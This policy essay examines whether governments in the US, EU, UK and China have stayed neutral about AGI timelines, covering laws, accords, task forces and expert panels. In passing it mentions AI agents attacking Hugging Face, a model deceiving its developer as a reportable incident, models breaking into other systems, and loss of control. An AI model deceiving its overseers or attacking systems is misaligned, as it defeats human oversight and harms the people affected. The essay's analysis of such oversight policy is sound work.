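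### Does hedging towards early AGI take a side?

Ord recommends that planning give extra weight to the possibility that transformative AI arrives early. He distinguishes this kind of hedging from betting on early arrival, which would mean neglecting the other possibilities. He thinks governments hedge too little, while people who already work on AI risk may have gone too far and begun to bet.

He also shows that short timelines need not rule out slow projects. A new book takes about five years to have much effect, and he puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so the book keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have had. The same reasoning applies to a government considering training specialists or founding a research institute.

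A simple model shows what hedging involves. Suppose a government divides a budget between preparing for early AGI and preparing for late AGI, and each doubling of the money spent on either brings the same additional benefit. Let *p* be the probability that AGI comes early, and let *w* be how many times more valuable that benefit is if AGI comes early than if it comes late. The best share of the budget to spend on the early case is

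*pw* / (*pw* + 1 − *p*).

If *p* is 20% and preparation is equally valuable in both cases, the share is 20%. The share rises to a third if preparation is twice as valuable in the early case, and to half if it is four times as valuable. With the same fourfold advantage, someone who put the chance of early AGI at 2% would spend about 8% of the budget on preparation, and someone who put it at 50% would spend 80%. Both would spend something on preparation, but they would disagree about how to spend most of the budget.

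They might not even agree that *w* is greater than one. Sarma and colleagues report the objection that money spent on speculative dangers is unavailable for present problems, and that the possibility of catastrophe can seem to justify almost any expense. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* points out that work on short timelines can build a research community that will still be useful if AGI comes late. But it adds that putting off some longer-term work has drawbacks, so a government that always dealt with the early case first would lose something.

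A fixed rule for which AGI arrival date to focus on is not neutral, because officials have to choose a forecast before they can apply it. Delaney, in *What timelines to act on*, tentatively suggests focusing on the 30th percentile of the forecast, the date by which there is a 30% chance that AGI will have arrived. On Kokotajlo's distribution, that date is around 2029. On the answers of the Forecasting Research Institute's experts, it is roughly the mid-2040s, after allowing for their 20% chance that AGI will not arrive this century.

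Sarma and colleagues openly argue that security policy should assume the shorter of the plausible timelines, because being unprepared for a dangerous ability would do far more harm than building the means to test for it too soon. This is convincing for testing facilities, which are fairly cheap and would have other uses. It doesn't automatically justify a licence or a ban, which would do much more harm if the short timelines were wrong.

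Hedging can be a genuine compromise when a government is dividing money. In research funding, for example, each camp can have some of its questions studied. Narayanan and Kapoor call compromise "healthy" there, though they reject it on nonproliferation. A government cannot split a decision to allow or forbid the release of an open model in the same way. Compulsory testing falls between the two. While models pass, testing takes companies time and money, which many sceptics could tolerate for the sake of better information. If a model fails and its developer disputes the result, officials will have to take a side by deciding whether the danger is real enough to justify withholding the product.

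## What have governments done, and did any of them stay neutral?

Most governments have avoided saying when AGI will arrive, which is the least demanding form of neutrality. Several have also passed laws that people on every side can support for their own reasons, mainly by requiring AI companies to disclose more about what they do. But no government's policies have had neutral effects. The United States is the clearest case of a government using neutral language while betting on one view. Its administration did not want to plan around speculation, but it also tried to speed up AI development and stop states from regulating it.

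### A "no regrets" plan to win a race

President Trump's AI policy starts from the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), a set of nonbinding goals that gives no date for AGI. According to the law firm McDermott Will & Emery's summary, *White House releases "America's AI Action Plan"*, the administration told federal agencies to remove rules that might slow AI development and to approve data centres faster. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, also lists more cautious measures in the plan, including research on how AI models work internally, better ways to evaluate them, assessments of national security risks and protection against biological threats.

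Dean Ball, the plan's lead writer, intended its measures to be worth taking whatever form transformative AI takes and whenever it comes. Some critics dismissed it as a "no regrets" document that avoided hard trade-offs. Ball replied in Hyperdimensional that "no regrets" was exactly the right posture, because governments should generally not plan around the imagined effects of breakthroughs that have not happened. He guessed that transformative AI would arrive between 2029 and 2035, but chose to keep that forecast out of the plan.

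His description fits the research and testing, which both the normal technology camp and the autonomous power camp want, but it fits the rest less well. The White House declares in the opening lines, reprinted in CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2025), that the United States is in "a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. People who expect AI to spread slowly have little reason to think that building the best model first will bring dominance. People who fear losing control of AI would regret removing rules and building data centres faster, whoever won the race. The race makes most sense to someone who expects AI to be immensely powerful and to stay under human control.

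A government can therefore act on a strong forecast without stating one. Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that belief in transformative AI creates this kind of competitive pressure, because the expected prize is so large that being first seems essential.

The administration did not consistently act as if it were in a race either. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that in December 2025 the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips, which are used to train and run AI, to approved customers in China. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, though none had shipped. A government convinced that a short race would decide the balance of power would be very unlikely to approve these sales. The approvals make more sense if AI is a long commercial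 contest in which American firms need to keep their customers, but months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive may be enough to explain them.

### Planning for AGI at the Pentagon

Congress came closer to neutrality in the defence authorization act for 2026. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025) gives the text of a provision that told the secretary of defence to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by April 2026. Its mandate does cover AGI. The committee has to:

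- write a policy for evaluating, adopting and governing AI more advanced than any that exists, including systems that "approach or achieve artificial general intelligence";
- analyse where the technologies that could lead to AGI are heading, "across multiple time horizons";
- assess whether America's adversaries are pursuing AGI, and develop ways to defend against it;
- plan how people will keep the ability to override AI in military operations.

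The committee must meet at least every three months. The deputy secretary of defence has to report its findings to Congress by January 31, 2027, and publish the unclassified part.

This is a good example of planning without picking a date. Sceptics might think it wastes generals' time, but they could accept it as they accept plans for other unlikely wars. Congress also avoided arguing over terminology. The U.S. Senate's *S2604* (2025) would have created an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee", but the final act uses a vaguer name and, as Lawfare notes, does not define AGI. Officials can start planning without a definition, but they would need one before they could make any policy take effect when AGI arrives.

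The committee is less neutral in its procedure, because everyone Congress named to it works in or with the defence department. Its mandate also ends in December 2027, which is odd for a body that has to consider several time horizons, because another committee will have to start again if AGI comes in 2035.

Meanwhile, the Pentagon's January strategy sought to prioritise speed in developing military AI, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by Congress's auditors. The auditors found that the office in charge of using AI responsibly had problems with staffing and coordination. The department was thus acting as if moving slowly were the greater danger, before its own committee had reported on whether it was.

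Some legislators had already heard a broader case for preparation in September 2025, when the Federation of American Scientists held a meeting at the Capitol for about 80 people, including Democratic congressmen Bill Foster and Ted Lieu. Its report, *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026), describes strong agreement on "no-regrets" steps, although participants disagreed widely about timelines. Options from the meeting included independent testing of AI, war games about loss of control, and a coordination centre modelled partly on the one for counterterrorism. The Federation concluded that the government still had no robust contingency plans for widespread harm caused by advanced AI.

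### The calls to slow down in September 2026

After AI agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, more people asked Washington to choose a side. More than 1,300 computer scientists urged the industry to slow down and the government to step in, deliberately echoing Albert Einstein's letter to President Roosevelt about nuclear weapons. Dario Amodei of Anthropic then called for a global slowdown, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman supported him. Sanger and Volz, who covered these events for The New York Times, found almost no substantive response from the government.

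When a reporter asked Trump whether he had any concerns about AI leading to human extinction, he answered, "No, I don't have any". He was worried about what would happen if the United States did not "win AI". The president had rejected one camp's forecast, so his government was no longer neutral even in its public statements.

The White House, however, told Sanger and Volz that it continued to balance innovation and security, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, said much the same at a conference. In practice, this largely meant a scheme Trump had created early in the summer, under which developers could voluntarily submit new models for a 30-day safety review. The scheme does not cover open models. A voluntary review would be enough if most developers are careful and a bad release does limited harm, but not if one careless release could do permanent damage.

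The administration also seems to have listened to some people much more than others. Michael Garcia, who left the federal cybersecurity agency in June, told Sanger and Volz that technology executives telephoned the president to complain about possible policies, which officials then changed or dropped. Some officials wanted to do more about AI safety but were afraid of getting ahead of Trump. This fails the procedural test whichever camp is right. (By September the executives themselves disagreed. While Amodei and Altman supported a slowdown, Nvidia's Jensen Huang said the cybersecurity industry had stirred up the new fears.)

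Sanger and Volz contrast this with the years after the September 11, 2001 attacks, when Vice President Dick Cheney developed the "1 percent doctrine". It held that the government had to act against even a remote chance of terrorists getting a nuclear weapon. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, puts the risk of mass extinction over the next decade above 10%. Cheney's doctrine is a poor model for AI policy because it leaves out how much harm the response might do. But the contrast suggests that Washington has no settled view of how likely a catastrophe must be before it acts. It apparently requires less proof of danger from an armed enemy than from an AI system that nobody intended to be dangerous.

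### Voluntary promises and a new name for AI

On September 29, Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's briefing *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the companies promised to monitor their models for dangerous abilities and for attempts to get into other computer systems, set up an internal team to check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee both. Trump called the arrangement "tremendous self-policing" and "morally binding", according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), but it has no formal means of enforcement.

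Officials followed it up on December 3 by meeting with SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies agreed to hire auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by January 31, 2027.

The reasons for the accord are about as neutral as possible, since people can want audits without holding any particular view of AGI. Its effects depend on whether companies keep promises that turn out to be expensive. If they don't, the government will have relied on voluntary commitments, as President Biden did with similar companies in 2023, but for much more powerful models.

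If a government does nothing, existing law also stays in force, and that law is not neutral about how fast companies develop AI. Crowell & Moring note that plaintiffs have filed antitrust suits against AI companies over alleged coordination to "pace" development. A company that coordinated with its rivals to slow down would therefore take a legal risk that a company racing ahead would not. The government could change this, for example by letting companies coordinate on safety under supervision, but it would first have to decide that slowing down might be worthwhile.

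In October Trump created a Super Intelligence Force of senior officials, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the group adopted its charter at a meeting on October 15 and has until mid-February to settle how the government should handle AI. At the meeting it asked the president's science advisers for a report on cybersecurity, biological risks and "model control and accountability", but discussed no new laws or rules. Its leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate late reports of incidents.

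The report's subjects are fairly chosen and include the autonomous power camp's main worry, but the Force's purpose is less neutral. ABC News' *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (2026) quotes Trump as saying it would "ensure that America continues to lead the World" in AI. Advisers who start from that aim will find it hard to recommend anything that slows American companies, even if the evidence supports it.

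The Force is also considering how to use existing liability laws against AI companies, and one of its vice chairs, Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, has opened an investigation into several of them. Like Narayanan and Kapoor, Ferguson has warned that companies might use safety concerns to lobby for rules that keep out competitors. Suing a company after an accident is a sensible policy for harm that a court can put right, but it presupposes that AI will not cause harm that a court cannot. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) describes the Justice Department's own task force, which targets foreign states, criminals and fraudsters who misuse AI.

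On the day he signed the accord, Trump also ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in most official documents. Mondaq's *The White House Adopts "Super Intelligence" Terminology And Launches SI-Powered America.gov* gives the official reason, which is that today's leading systems go well beyond what people imagined when they coined the old term. The government had previously avoided forecasting superintelligence, but it was now declaring, in effect, that superintelligence already existed. The order changed almost nothing in law, because "super intelligence" has the same legal meaning as "artificial intelligence" for now, as Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains. However, the order also required an adviser to propose a new statutory definition within 60 days.

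Some members of Congress want to ban superintelligence, but a federal document may now use the word for an ordinary program that predicts late deliveries, which makes the debate harder to follow.

### State laws, and Washington's opposition to them

American states have gone further than the federal government in regulating the most advanced AI. After Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he asked a group of scholars for advice, and they published the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. The group's leaders, who included the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, favoured more disclosure, outside assessment of AI models, protection for whistleblowers and a system for reporting incidents. They wrote that they did not know whether the people who feared the most extreme risks were right, but that inaction would be extremely harmful if they were. Including a disputed forecast in this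 way is more candid than leaving it out, because readers can see how much of the case depends on it. Rather little of the report's case did, since most of the recommendations would also help with fraud and ordinary accidents.

California followed much of this advice in SB 53, and two other states have passed similar laws. The trade publication The Paypers and the law firm Morrison Foerster describe their main duties for large developers:

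| Law | Takes effect | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework; report critical incidents within 15 days; protect whistleblowers |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework; report critical incidents within 72 hours; pay up to $1 million for a first violation |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027 | Similar duties, plus an independent audit every year from 2028 |

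New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, presented her state's law as a way to build a common standard with California while the federal government lagged. None of these laws limits how powerful a model may be or makes a developer wait for a licence. They come close to neutrality of reasons, and they are process rules of the kind Casper and colleagues recommended.

Legislators still had to take sides on details. SB 53 treats a model's deception of its developer as a critical incident only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A sceptic would say that this keeps trivial test results out of incident reports, while someone who expects an AI takeover would say that the first signs will appear in such tests.

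The Trump administration has tried to stop states from passing such laws. In December 2025 the president ordered the attorney general to set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court. In Utah, a Republican legislator proposed a bill that would have made large developers publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the White House wrote to the state Senate's leader in February that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill. The bill had passed a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate.

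The administration had a reason that doesn't depend on timelines: companies would find a single national standard easier to follow than dozens of state laws. But Congress had not passed one, so blocking the state laws would initially leave no rules at all. That works out well only if AI stays manageable until Congress acts. The White House also opposed transparency measures that both camps accept.

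Supporters of federal preemption, which means overriding state laws, also rely on contested forecasts. The trade group CCIA estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that the group expects from faster AI adoption, based on its own productivity assumptions. Anyone who considers guesses about superintelligence too weak to justify restrictions should also consider this estimate too weak to justify removing them.

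Washington may soon change course. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. Members of both parties have suggested measures ranging from compulsory off-switches to a ban on superintelligence. The most developed bill, the FRONTIER Act, would originally have prevented states from adding duties on transparency, audits and incident reporting. Its Democratic author is rewriting it so that stricter state laws would survive. Lau and colleagues report that the new version would also require disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to watch for an intelligence explosion too, so such a rule may not appeal only to people who expect one.

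### A forecast in a European budget speech

Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, is unusual among leaders in having named a date for when AI would approach human reasoning. In May 2025 she told a conference that officials had once expected this around 2050 and now expected it in 2026. A group of scientists later wrote to ask her to retract the statement, objecting that it relied on claims by the heads of AI companies, who had products to sell, rather than on scientific evidence.

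AI's mathematical results in 2026 make her forecast look better than the scientists expected, at least in mathematics, although "approach human reasoning" is vague enough to be hard to refute. The scientists' complaint about her sources was still fair.

She did not need the forecast for her argument, which was that the Union's next seven-year budget should be flexible because nobody could tell where innovation would lead. She could have cited the history of changing forecasts, which supports that argument better than any single forecast does, and no camp would have asked for a retraction.

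The Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, doesn't depend on her date. Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" must test them for dangerous weaknesses, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models from theft. A code of practice from July 2025, which companies can sign to show that they comply, names four risks that signatories must always consider: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Independent experts drafted the code with comments from around a thousand participants, a form of procedural neutrality that few governments have attempted on this scale. The list includes risks that each camp cares about, although sceptics have to accept that loss of control is worth checking for.

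In July 2026 the Union postponed a different part of the Act, the duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. According to The National Law Review, these duties will now apply from December 2027 and August 2028. Officials delayed them because the technical standards that companies would need were late. Although the Union endorsed no view of AGI, the delay affects people unequally. It postpones protection against the harms that are easiest to prove, such as discrimination and unreliable decisions. These familiar harms matter most to people who consider AI a normal technology or an oversold one. The duties for the most powerful models stayed in place.

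### Britain's scenarios and China's two messages

The British government tried to avoid choosing a forecast by describing several futures. For the 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, its Government Office for Science wrote five scenarios for 2030. In one, powerful AI arrives unpredictably. In another, AI spreads through the economy while people struggle to judge whether it is safe. In the other three, AI disrupts employment, is misused by criminals and careless companies, or falls short of expectations. The office called the scenarios tools for testing policies, not predictions, and gave no probabilities.

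Setting out five scenarios comes close to neutrality in official statements, and it is useful because a minister can ask whether a proposed law would work in each one. The office still had to judge how many disappointing futures to include, and chose one out of five. Readers may also assume that the five are equally likely, which nobody claimed. Because the scenarios stop at 2030, they are of little use to someone who thinks the dangerous period will begin later.

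Britain founded the AI Safety Institute in 2023 to test advanced AI models. The government gave it no power to block a release, so it could inform ministers without restricting anyone. In February 2025 ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute and said it would concentrate on serious dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Knowing what a model can do is useful whether AGI arrives soon or much later. But the choice of subjects favours those who worry about catastrophe over those who worry about everyday unfairness, and a government makes a choice like this whenever it decides which experts to hire.

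Chinese officials have combined a focus on spreading AI widely with concern about losing control of it, which Western writers usually assign to opposing camps. The State Council's "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 aims for new AI devices and agents to reach more than 90% adoption by 2030. Participants at the Federation of American Scientists' meeting contrasted this focus on spreading AI through existing industries with the American pursuit of breakthroughs. The policy fits the normal technology view that the gains come from adoption. But in September 2025, Chinese standards officials published a new version of their AI safety framework that lists loss of control among the risks. At the Washington summit in September 2026, Xi Jinping said that China and the United States should ensure that AI is "always under human control", according to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*.

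These positions are consistent, because a government can promote the use of current AI while fearing what future systems might do. But China doesn't claim to be neutral. If most devices and agents run on AI by 2030 and the systems then become hard to control, Chinese society will be more exposed than if it had adopted AI more slowly.

The summit did produce one measure that makes sense under every forecast of AGI. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reports that the US and China agreed to create a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange planned by November. The channel could prevent a misunderstanding whether criminals, a software fault or an out-of-control AI system caused the incident. Trump did not intend it to lead to limits on AI. Before the meeting, he wrote that he wanted to leave the technology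 "exactly where it is", and said that China agreed.

### Can expert panels inform without prescribing?

Governments have also set up international panels to describe the evidence and leave the decisions to politicians. In *The Honest Broker* (2007), the political scientist Roger Pielke distinguishes three roles for experts, which offer a way to judge these panels. An issue advocate uses expertise to narrow the choice towards one policy. An honest broker sets out the range of policies so people with different values can choose. A science arbiter answers factual questions and stays away from policy. Pielke thinks this last role works when people share a goal and the facts can settle what to do, as when a tornado is approaching and everyone wants to survive, but works badly in disputes like the one over abortion, where more facts would not produce agreement.

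Nearly everyone in the dispute over AGI wants to avoid extinction, but they disagree about liberty, how much risk is acceptable, and what the facts are.

The *International AI Safety Report*, which governments commissioned at Bletchley Park, has mostly avoided recommending policies, as promised. Its account of the evidence dilemma is even-handed. It also covers futures to 2030 in which AI progress slows, continues or accelerates, and people from opposing camps helped to write the second edition. Its chair, Yoshua Bengio, campaigns in his own name for much stronger precautions and signed the 2023 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. That gives sceptics some reason to be wary, but having a large group of writers who disagree is a reasonable safeguard against one person's views dominating the report.

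The report is nevertheless closer to Pielke's science arbiter than to his honest broker. It explains what AI can do, what might go wrong and which technical safeguards exist, but it does not compare policy options such as licensing, building resilience or waiting. It also concentrates on risks without weighing them against AI's benefits, so a minister who read nothing else would learn much more about the reasons for caution than about its drawbacks.

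The United Nations at first acted more as an advocate. In 2023 its secretary-general, António Guterres, proposed new steps towards global governance of AI and said that "scientists and experts" had declared it an existential threat on a par with nuclear war. Fisher and Severini criticise him for presenting this as the uniform view of experts, who were deeply divided about the danger and about whether AGI would transform society at all. He was entitled to argue for global rules, but by attributing his reasons to experts as a whole, he made a contested judgment look like a scientific finding. Pielke calls this practice stealth issue advocacy.

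The UN General Assembly chose a better procedure in August 2025, when it created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The panel's 40 members serve in a personal capacity and must produce an annual report that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", wording similar to that used by the UN's climate panel. The Assembly limited the panel to non-military AI, which made agreement easier but excludes much of what the US and China fear from each other.

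Leaving out recommendations won't make such a panel neutral. A report that focuses on escaped AI agents will lead readers to favour licences, and one that focuses on slow adoption in poorer countries will lead them to favour subsidies, even if neither mentions a policy. On Pielke's account, the members would do better to discuss policies openly and explain what each would achieve if AGI came soon, late or never. Sarma and colleagues at RAND did something like this when they sorted policies by how much each depends on timelines, though they wrote for a government that wants to stay ahead of its rivals.
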